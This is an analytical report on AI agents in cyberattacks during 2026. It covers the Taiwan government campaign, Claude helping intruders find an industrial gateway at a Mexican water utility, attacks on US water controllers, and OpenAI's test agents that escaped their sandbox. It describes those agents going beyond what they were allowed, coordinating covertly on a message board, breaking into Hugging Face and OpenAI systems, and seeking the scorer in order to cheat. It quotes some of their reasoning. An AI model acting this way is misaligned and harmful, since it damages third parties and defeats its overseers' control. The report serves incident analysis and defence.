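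The ministry has confirmed an attack in the same month, with the same two agent programs, that led to a leak of government data. This makes it very likely that Dream found a real campaign, but the evidence for the campaign's size comes only from Dream. Neither the statement as reported nor the bulletin mentions the 12 waves, the eight sub-agents, the 21 systems, the 85 accounts or the 2,564 records. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026), an analysis by another security company, wrongly attributes several of these figures to the ministry.

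If the last wave was on 4 July, the ministry's warnings began 16 days later. The ministry might have needed that long to notice or investigate, or it might have been responding to later attacks that Dream's archive did not cover. It is also unclear who noticed first, because the Taipei Times (2026), citing the Financial Times, credits Dream, while the ministry credits its own monitoring.

The nuclear safety agency and the energy companies belong to the Taiwan campaign, as do the 12 waves and the eight sub-agents, although some articles repeat these details without naming Taiwan. According to the passage of Dream's post that CyberScoop quotes, the operation expanded to government suppliers, the nuclear safety agency, a government email system and at least seven energy companies, "scanning them all in parallel" for weaknesses. Blanchard and Satter also report that the agents scanned the nuclear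 safety agency.

Other accounts go further. Lagonsin writes that the operation "moved into" the agency and the energy companies. *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet CBINEWS, says that the attackers breached them. Neither gives details of a breach, and the ministry's published account doesn't mention the agency or the companies. The public evidence therefore supports scanning, in which an intruder looks for a way in, but not a breach. Even a breach of the regulator's office computers would not have given the agents control of a reactor.

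The most detailed criticism of Dream's report comes from Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, quoted in TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* (2026). He points out that the report does not identify the AI model, give technical traces for defenders to search for, or include confirmation from a victim. The ministry has since supplied some of that confirmation. He also found that the report contradicts itself, because its summary says that the attackers installed hidden ways back into the system, while the body says that an access control blocked one. This affects the severity of the attack, because an intruder with a way back in can return after the victim has changed its passwords.

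There is little evidence of who ran the campaign. Dream noticed that the operators' notes were in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and that other files were in Traditional Chinese. Hogue-Spears observes that only the notes are evidence about the attacker, since Taiwanese government files are in Traditional Chinese. Tenable considers a contractor close to the Chinese state, or a patriotic volunteer, slightly more likely than the state itself. It notes that no other company has corroborated Dream's analysis.

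The campaign reached level 3 if Dream is right that people chose the first targets and the agents did the rest. The ministry described a "hybrid" of manual and agent work, which suggests that people carried out some of the intrusion themselves and would put the campaign at a lower level. Both accounts could be right if the ministry counted the operators' preparation as manual work, or if it investigated attacks outside the four days in Dream's account.

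### Was it the first fully autonomous attack on a government?

Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, believes the Taiwan attack was the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack against a government, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). SecureWorld went further in its headline, calling it the first "confirmed" case. The claims that the attack was fully automated and that it was the first both have problems.

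Dream itself calls the attack "near-autonomous". It stresses that people must carefully adjust such a system, which is "more work than 'just' running a model". Kevin Surace, head of the security company TokenCore, lists the human contributions in Tenable's analysis: people selected the targets, set the objectives, assembled the system and reportedly deceived the model about the purpose of the work. A security researcher quoted in The Next Web's *Taiwan says AI agents helped hack its government in four days* says there is "still a human in there somewhere".

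The attack has not been shown to be "fully autonomous", even by the more generous standard of level 3. That level allows for some human involvement, since every attack has a human somewhere and a standard no attack could meet would be useless. But the ministry reports manual operations as part of the attack, and nobody has published evidence that they were only preparation.

Agents had entered government systems before. Anthropic's report lists government agencies among the targets that Claude entered in 2025. The security company Trend Micro describes a group that compromised six government bodies in Mexico between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. An agent supported the group from initial entry to movement through the networks. These incidents refute a claim to "the first attack on a government by AI agents", but not a claim limited to near-autonomous attacks, because people seem to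 have been more closely involved in both cases.

Even that limited claim covers only publicly known attacks. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd told SecureWorld that this was not the first AI-driven attack on a government, only "the first one we've heard about". He offers no earlier example, but the AI Incident Database lists another case from the same month, an intrusion at Thailand's finance ministry dated 9 July 2026. After gaining access, the attacker reportedly left a Hermes agent to work unattended. The two cases are dated only five days apart, so it would be rash to assume that they happened in the order recorded.

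The Taiwan case can defensibly be called the first publicly reported one in which agents appear to have carried out most of a successful intrusion into a government without approval at each stage. This is tentative because the evidence for the missing approvals comes only from Dream.

### How much people did in each campaign

| | Claude campaign, 2025 | Session log, May 2026 | Taiwan, July 2026 |
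|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the targets | People | The agent | People at first, then the agents (Dream) |
| Human decisions during the attack | Approval to attack, to use stolen passwords and to take data | None recovered after the first task | None at each step (Dream); some manual operations (ministry) |
| Known result | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets | No entry by the agent | A data leak (ministry); 85 accounts and 2,564 records (Dream) |
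| Level of autonomy | Between 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 (Dream); between 2 and 3 (ministry) |

Only Anthropic put a percentage on the human share of the work, and a comparable figure would be hard to calculate for the other campaigns. Anthropic's figure covers work during the attack but not the time spent building the system, which Dream judged to be considerable. An operator needs to do most of that building only once, though. Suppose he spends 80 hours building a system and 20 minutes supervising each attack. A single attack would take him more than 80 hours in total, but over a hundred attacks the average would fall to 68 minutes. Unit 42 found that the Zhuhai operator had set up his system to save and reuse successful procedures, so he was at least preparing to save time in this way.

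More autonomy did not mean more damage in these cases. The agent with the least apparent supervision failed to break into anything, while its operator succeeded by hand. The targets and flaws were different, so this is not a fair comparison of humans and agents, but it is a reason not to treat the level of autonomy as a measure of severity. It also weakens Tenable's argument that the barrier to this kind of attack is collapsing. Tenable sees no link between the Zhuhai operator and whoever attacked Taiwan, and bases its argument on the similarity of their tools. The tools were similar, but the Zhuhai operator's agent did not get similar results.

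The agents' success depended heavily on the weaknesses they found. A login requirement stopped one of them, and Dream attributes the breaches in Taiwan to weak passwords and exposed services. Taiwan's authorities seem to have drawn the same lesson. According to SecureWorld, the ministry found that the attackers worked through backup and test systems. At the end of August, the National Information Sharing and Analysis Center told agencies in *In response to emerging AI cybersecurity threats and cybersecurity incidents* (2026) to list systems that were idle, no longer needed or never meant to be public.

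The three cases are also a skewed sample. Anthropic can see only attacks that use Claude. The other two campaigns are known in detail because the attackers' working files were exposed to outsiders, in one case through a mistake by the agent.

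## Water, power and industrial controllers: how close agents have come to physical equipment

In the Taiwan campaign, agents scanned energy companies and a nuclear regulator, but no public evidence shows that they got in. An intrusion at a Mexican water utility six months earlier came closer to physical equipment. An AI model found a possible route from the utility's office network towards the plant's controls and tried to use it, but failed.

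### The water utility in Monterrey

Servicios de Agua y Drenaje de Monterrey provides water and sewerage to roughly five million people, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic's Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026). Hackers got into its office systems in January 2026, during a campaign against Mexican government bodies that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. The security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attackers' material in late February, then asked the industrial security company Dragos to help with the part about the utility. *AI in the Breach* summarises Dragos' findings from more than 350 files, most of them AI-written attack scripts.

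Accounts of the wider campaign differ. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* describes a single hacker, and Live Science describes a small group. Both count nine government agencies, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations plus the utility. The known harm was data theft. Live Science quotes figures from Gambit that include 195 million identities and tax records. That is more than Mexico's population, so the total must include duplicates, companies or dead people.

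The attackers used two commercial products, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, tested and repaired the tools, while the GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. SC Media reports that Claude ran about 75% of the remote commands sent to government computers. Claude's main tool was a 17,000-line program built from publicly known methods. Dragos found nothing new in those methods but was struck that Claude did in hours what would normally take days or weeks.

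The attackers had asked Claude to survey the office network but had not told it to look for industrial systems. Claude found a gateway, a program that passes data between industrial equipment and office computers and lets staff monitor and control the plant from a web page. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, it recognised the gateway's importance and recommended it as a priority target. It then read the manufacturer's documents, listed likely passwords and tried them in two automated rounds, but none worked. The attackers went back to stealing data, and Dragos found no evidence that they ever saw the equipment behind the gateway.

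It is less clear who decided to attack the gateway. Dragos stresses what Claude did without being asked, but Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) says the attacker told Claude to attack. Both accounts could be true if Claude found and recommended the target and a person approved it. That would put the case between levels 2 and 3 on the four-level scale, like the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude.

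The attempt failed because the utility's password was not on Claude's lists. A single password is weak protection for a city's water supply, so in that sense the attackers came close. But Dragos does not say how much of the plant a person could have controlled after logging in, and the attackers would still have needed to know what to change. Dragos also calls the route a "viable access pathway", which is too strong a description because nobody managed to use it.

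Dragos concludes more broadly that models can increase the number of potential attackers, because far more intruders know how to break into office networks than know anything about industrial equipment, and a model can identify that equipment for all of them. Suppose that 1,000 groups get into utilities' office networks in a year and only ten would recognise a gateway. If a model identifies it for the other 990 and one in ten of them tries to get through, the number of attempts rises from 10 to 109. The size of the increase depends on motive, though. Many intruders want data or money, and the Monterrey attackers gave up on the gateway after two rounds.

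Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that preventive measures such as passwords will become less effective on their own. In this case, a password was enough. Dragos also says that it has not seen agents compromise industrial systems by themselves, and that some public discussion has amplified fear and hype. This is easier to trust because it runs against the company's commercial interest.

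### What US agencies reported about water systems and controllers

The attacks on American water systems in summer 2026 affected physical equipment and took place while Iran was at war with the United States and Israel. In April, the EPA (2026), the US environmental regulator, joined the FBI and two other agencies in warning that attackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting equipment at water and wastewater plants, in some cases disrupting it. The agencies updated the warning on 22 July, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*.

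A few days later an operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the pump at the town's treatment plant had stopped. Braham asked its 1,700 or so residents to save water and drew on a local tank, and workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by taking manual control of the pump (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). Attackers had hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. In Clayton County, Georgia, officials told residents to boil their water after a pumping station failed. *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also reports pressure loss and flooding, but says officials found no evidence of unsafe drinking water.

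The attackers targeted programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. Many of these controllers were reachable from the internet, and some still had their default passwords. Four sets of official findings describe this activity, and only the last involves AI.

| Official findings | Equipment | What the attackers did | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
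| April advisory, updated 22 July | Controllers at water plants and other sites | Disrupted some equipment and altered controllers' programs | None |
| FBI and EPA, 30 July | Rockwell Automation controllers at water utilities in at least seven states | Changed settings and passwords, so that operators lost sight of their equipment | None |
| CISA's count for July | More than 100 water-sector systems exposed to the internet | Targeted them, without significant disruption | None |
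| Five agencies, 19 August | Siemens controllers in several industries | Surveyed sites and developed attack tools | AI wrote the scripts |

The details of the 30 July advisory come from the law firm Frantz Ward's *Escalating Cyber Threats to U.S. Water Systems*. CISA said it observed malicious activity "targeting" more than 100 water systems, in at least 12 states according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. CPO Magazine quotes CISA's wording but also describes the systems as "affected", although some of the attempts may have failed. CISA counted systems rather than utilities, and one utility can have several.

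In August 2026, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers are using AI to write scripts against Siemens controllers, and that this greatly reduces the expertise and time needed. The agencies list the most targeted sectors as water, energy, chemicals, food and agriculture, manufacturing and commercial buildings. They judge that the attackers are probably preparing for later disruption, but they report no damage and do not identify the attackers.

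Two news reports about the attacks on water systems can both be true, though they seem to conflict. CBINEWS wrote on 17 August that there was no evidence of AI in the attacks. Eight days later, Sabin wrote that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device that had played a key role in them. The controllers in the 30 July advisory came from Rockwell, the scripts in the August advisory were for Siemens controllers, and the agencies do not connect the scripts to any of the July disruptions.

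The lack of evidence that the July attackers used AI is also not strong proof that they worked without it. A controller with a changed password looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote the script that changed it. But the attackers needed little help because the original passwords still worked, so the July disruptions are poor evidence of what AI adds.

The Siemens advisory is the best official evidence that AI-written code is reaching the controllers of physical equipment, but it doesn't make clear how far the attackers have gone. The five agencies say in one passage that attackers are both reading and changing data on controllers, and in another that they are using read access to prepare for future changes. The agencies don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. They describe people using AI to write tools, which is level 1 or 2 on the scale, and don't claim that an agent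 chose a plant and attacked it.

Some summaries claim much more than this. OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an entry in an AI incident database, says the use of AI "has already resulted in harm or disruption". The entry labels that text as AI-generated.

### The British generator

On 22 August 2026 the Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. Almost everything known about the case comes from that report, according to SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days*. The UK's energy department has confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" and told The Irish Times (2026) that the wider energy system was never at risk. The National Cyber Security Centre had reportedly received no outage reports from regulated power station operators,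 which is consistent with the department's confirmation if the generator was too small to be regulated.

The government has not formally blamed anyone, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American cases. He also said the type of plant and the devices involved were unknown, so it is hard to see what technical evidence could support the link. Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, told SecurityWeek that the attacker was probably Iran but that "probably isn't enough in geopolitics", since another country could have posed as Iran.

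None of these accounts attributes any part of the shutdown to AI. ThreatCluster's *AI Cyberattacks Targeting Critical Infrastructure Escalate* (2026), a page that combines several news stories, presents the shutdown as a sign of the growing threat of "AI-driven cyberattacks", but it offers no evidence about the British plant. Based on public information, the shutdown is evidence that a cyberattack can stop a small generator for days, but it should not count towards an estimate of what AI agents have done.

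### What protects physical equipment, and what AI weakens

Attackers who want to wreck industrial plants have mostly failed, and Help Net Security argues that they lack the engineering knowledge. It draws on a review by the security company Kaspersky of about 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. In one, an intruder who understood refrigeration changed the settings of a cooling system at an Israeli food producer, destroying its compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. By contrast, ZionSiphon, a program designed to sabotage Israeli water plants, deleted itself before it did anything.

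ZionSiphon, the second example, supports the argument less well than the first. It deleted itself because of a logic error in its code, not because its makers misunderstood water treatment. They had also left the sabotage function unfinished, perhaps because they didn't know enough about water treatment to complete it. A language model could help with both problems, but it is probably better at fixing the code.

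John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, thinks AI is removing the knowledge barrier to attacking industrial systems. In CBINEWS's account of his argument, these systems have relied on obscurity, because only a few experts understood them and attackers rarely did. He argues that this knowledge is now available on demand and that an attacker can have an agent learn the system and do the work. He therefore expects groups a tier below the strongest states to gain abilities that only those states used to have.

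Industrial security specialists are more cautious. Dragos says current models give attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems, and specialists who spoke to Sabin said AI does not fundamentally change how hackers break in. Hultquist's claim is about how many people can use the existing methods, so both points are consistent with it. Dragos's account of Monterrey supports his claim, because the attackers showed no real knowledge of industrial systems and Claude supplied that knowledge.

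They disagree more about how much of the necessary knowledge a model can supply. A manual explains what a controller can do, but whether closing a particular valve would do any harm depends on how that plant is built. Chris Hughes, a water operator in Vermont, is among those who told McLaughlin that poisoning a water supply remotely might be difficult. An agent could find some of these details about the plant in documents on its network, if the operator keeps them there and up to date.

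The best evidence comes from tests by the US consultancy Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory of industrial equipment, reported in Townsend (2026), *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*. The models met every objective in eight scenarios, working on systems they had not seen before, adapting when something blocked them and moving physical equipment. These tests go further than the AISI range, where the equipment was simulated. They also weaken the view that a lack of local knowledge will keep agents out, though a laboratory may be simpler than a treatment plant that several generations of engineers have altered. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reports the more modest result that Claude could help hackers plan attacks on the kind of controllers water utilities use.

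Separate networks are another barrier, but AI reduces how long they delay an attacker. Dragos says that Claude identified the Monterrey gateway within hours of the attackers' entry, and that a person would have taken considerably longer. In the Booz Allen laboratory, the models needed just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the industrial controls. A defender who would have caught an intruder on the third day may now be too late. In Monterrey, though, the barrier held even after Claude had found the gateway. Separation does not protect a plant that has connected its controllers directly to a mobile phone network, as many of the plants on CISA's July list had.

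Manual operation is the defence that AI weakens least, because no program can stop a worker from turning a valve by hand. Braham had its water back in a couple of hours this way. Among other defences, *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* recommends "analogue resilience", which would include the ability to run a plant manually. But manual operation takes staff, so a small utility would find it harder to keep up for a month than for a weekend. The July attacks forced some utilities into "sustained manual operations", according to an email quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

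According to the Inquirer, the FBI and CISA said in the 22 July advisory that hackers had altered controllers' programs so that equipment could enter unsafe conditions without alerting operators. The attackers in the Siemens advisory also target controllers designed for safety functions. An attacker who can reprogram a controller can disable alarms that depend on it, but a mechanical valve that opens under excess pressure will still work. Nobody has reported that AI helped with this tampering.

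Geography also limits the harm. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) points out that water systems generally don't connect to one another, so an attack disrupts one community, whereas an attack on electricity transmission could disrupt several states. One community can still be large, as Monterrey is. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Sewer Systems are Surprisingly Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks* argues that this fragmentation once protected the sector but now mostly handicaps it, because thousands of utilities must each fix their own flaws while an attacker can target many at once. The July attackers reached many utilities within days, apparently by looking for the same exposed equipment everywhere. Agents would make that even easier, but each break-in would still affect only one community.

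### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026 a run of failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's communications breakdown grounded aircraft for hours. Many people suspected an attack, and some suspected AI. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, reports that the failures set off panic buying.

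Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) found no support for the idea that the outages were a linked attack in their Associated Press report, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. The problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions, and the US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that hackers had caused them. A cyberattack did breach an unclassified CIA system that month. That breach does not explain a failed server upgrade at Microsoft, though a reader could easily take it as evidence of a linked attack because the report mentions it in the same paragraph as the outages.

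Clusters like this also happen by chance. Suppose 200 organisations are so well known that their failures make international news, and each has a serious outage once every two years. That makes about two outages a week on average. If they are independent, five or more will fall in the same week two or three times a year. The timing alone is therefore weak evidence of an attack, though the calculation doesn't rule out a common cause or account for how severe the November failures were.

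AI did have an indirect role in the NSA's outage. AI tools are finding flaws faster, so organisations are hurrying to patch them before hackers can use them, and a hurried patch can break something else. The US director of national intelligence attributed the outage to this kind of patching. AI can therefore contribute to a failure that no agent or attacker caused. Counting such failures as "AI cyberattacks" would overstate hostile use and obscure the disruption that finding flaws quickly can cause.

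Fixing software flaws could be more disruptive in industry. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer for the city of Waco, Texas, told McLaughlin that operators cannot update controllers on demand, because the manufacturer has to certify the fix and the plant may have to stop while they install it. For some devices, no fix exists. A water company that learns of a new flaw may therefore have to decide whether to schedule a shutdown or keep running and risk an intrusion.

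## OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had told them to attack it, whereas people had started the intrusions in Taiwan and Monterrey. The agents were taking the ExploitGym test and left the test environment to look for ways to cheat. This is a clear example of level 4, unintended access. It is unusually well documented because both companies published long accounts and OpenAI let outside researchers read what the agents wrote as they worked.

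### Warnings from May to early July

The test environment had no direct connection to the internet. Agents could install software packages through a shared internal service, which fetched them from outside. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone.

On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that required documents it could not open. It tried to break into the shared service to reach them. The attempt failed, but the agent happened to leave a file there. Four days later another agent, whose task was also missing a file, left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. More agents found notes like this and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May agents were using the service to get onto the internet.

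The same day, more than six weeks before the July break-in, agents in separate research created material on Hugging Face's site using login credentials that its users had exposed online. OpenAI, whose technical report of 26 August gives these dates, has found no link between the two episodes.

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this at the time. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the shared service, and the next day a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the test and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

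On 4 July the agents' continued activity overloaded the service and caused an outage. The next day OpenAI found an unauthorised administrator account. It took the service offline, blocked the flaw the agents had used, reported it to the software's maker and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. Tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or why it mattered. Other staff had come across it twice by then.

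The decision of 27 June is easier to understand because a test of attack ability produces attacks, so an alert that would be an emergency on an office network can look routine. But the agents were assigned to exploit one particular program, not OpenAI's own network. The July repair had a similar weakness, because it removed a flaw but left in place the agents that had been looking for flaws.

The delay may also have affected the model. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the start of training for a new "highly persistent" model to 11 June. OpenAI confirms that the model behind most of the July activity trained while the message board and the internet access existed. It could therefore have earned rewards for results it got through them. If OpenAI had closed the loophole in May, it might also have prevented the model from training with that access.

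### The break-in

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through previously unknown flaws in the shared service. They then broke into Hugging Face by exploiting flaws in its systems and using credentials that its users had already exposed online.

By that evening the agents had a new message board. On 9 July they took over an unsecured application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the rest of the campaign. Modal's own platform was not compromised. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents.

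The compromise of Hugging Face itself began early on Saturday 11 July, when an agent obtained secret credentials from one of the company's machines. That afternoon an agent ran its first command on a production worker, one of the machines that process datasets for the public site. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters, groups of machines managed together. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also held credentials for the company's internal network, cloud accounts and staff messaging system.

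The agents took little of what they could reach. According to Hugging Face's timeline of 27 July, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a related test. The agents also read some operational records of searches. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models. One agent changed a private code repository and proposed the change as a draft, but the draft never became part of the company's software.

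Adrien Carreira, an engineer at Hugging Face, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He notes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) that every destructive request it sent to the company's cloud provider was only a simulation. This is good evidence about how these agents behaved, but weak evidence about how much harm such an intrusion can do. The agents mostly left customers' data alone because they had no use for it, but a criminal group with the same access would have had many uses for it.

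Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions from the campaign, an average of nearly three a minute over four and a half days. Most of them failed. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the actions took place on 11 July. A person who failed that often would probably have given up or run out of time, but an agent loses very little when an attempt fails.

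Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but the attack was already fading. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped at the same moment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, think an outside process probably ended those runs, but they don't know which one. The attack might have gone further if those agents had kept running for another day.

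### How Hugging Face found the intrusion and why models refused to help

Hugging Face uses a language model to search its security records for signals that deserve attention. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a combination of such signals revealed the compromise. The disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, dates the discovery to "earlier this week". If that means Monday, agents had already been running code inside the company since Saturday afternoon. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

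Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what the intruder had done. It gave the log to its own AI agents, and says they did in hours what would usually take days. The first models it tried were commercial ones, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They refused much of the work because the analysis meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

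Hugging Face called this an asymmetry, since the attacker had no usage policy to obey while the defender's tools would not work. It first guessed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with bypassed safeguards or an unrestricted open-weight model. In fact the agents were running inside OpenAI, which had reduced their safeguards for a test, so the case does not show a criminal bypassing the protections on a public product.

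The evidence is stronger for the defender's side of the asymmetry. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refusing requests for security work from another team. Two cases show that the problem exists, but not how often legitimate defenders run into it.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued more broadly that American models should not face limits on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But a safeguard that blocks defenders from working with attack code also blocks attackers with the same code, so removing it would help both. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models, and it advises defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. A provider can also approve known defenders in advance, as OpenAI did for Hugging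 Face after the incident. Open-weight models may not always be an easy fallback for American companies, since the US government was considering a ban on open-source models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*.

The agents stole little customer data, but cleaning up after them was hard. They had scattered test code across Hugging Face's machines, and staff struggled to distinguish it from real intrusion tools. When in doubt, staff rebuilt the system from a clean copy. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure, citing the *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. One of the post-mortem's authors, writing for SANS's training course *SEC536*, argues that rebuilding is better than trying to reconstruct an attack path that an agent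 may have hallucinated. Estimates of the harm from an agent's intrusion should include this cleanup work, even when the agent takes nothing of value.

### How OpenAI learned that it was responsible

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish, and that it did not know which model was involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

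OpenAI's agents were still running and had returned to OpenAI's own network. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents took full control of a machine outside their test environment and read 956 secrets from a credential store. They ended up with administrator access to a research cluster. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and got in using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

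Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them while dealing with an intrusion into its own systems. It had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident and said so publicly on 21 July.

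OpenAI needed evidence from Hugging Face to recognise an attack that its own agents had finished a week before. Its first announcement credits its security team with discovering the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but the announcement does not mention the alert on 27 June. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026), Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called for "far more details". The events of May became public in a conference talk in early August. Willison's detailed timeline of that talk does not include the June alert, which is in the full report published three weeks later.

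Schneier asks why the United States has not charged OpenAI under its computer crime law, and how the case differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that got out of the lab. One difference is that Robert Morris meant the program he released in 1988 to spread to other people's computers, while nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. A claim that OpenAI was careless would have more support, since its staff had seen agents breaking out of their restrictions and the tests had continued.

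### What the outside investigators found

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them sent over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% took part.

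About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, with its safeguards reduced for the test. One of the GPT-5.6 agents repeated the attack on a production worker, and another copied private data into a public dataset, so the behaviour was not limited to the research model. The investigators do not say how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, so the 5% figure does not show that GPT-5.6 was less likely to join.

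In the transcripts, agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task, and they sometimes asked whether it was ethical. This contradicts Forlini's statement in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent noted that attacking outside systems was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Such doubts seldom changed what an agent did, though a few agents refused to take part and one refrained from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first agent dropped the idea. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of these agents did so.

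The inquiry was tightly limited. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. The agreed questions also left out OpenAI's safeguards, its response, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators had no access to the main model, so they could not rerun it to test their explanations.

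Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by the findings.

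The amount of material was probably a bigger problem. The investigators couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. That model had taken part in the incident. It made mistakes, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could have misled the investigators without their noticing. Agents in the incident had also tried to mislead the automated scoring, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small falsified entries. The message count is fairly reliable because it comes largely from simple pattern searches, but statements about the agents' reasons deserve more caution.

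### Answers or the scorer: two accounts of the motive

OpenAI first explained the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face reached the same view from its own evidence. Wijk and colleagues, however, concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about the scorer, the program that would mark their work.

Many agents didn't need an answer key because they had already cheated to get the secret their task asked for. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scorer to also check whether they had obtained the secret through the assigned flaw. They looked for records of earlier tests on Hugging Face that might show how this check worked.

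The investigators had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave as they joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
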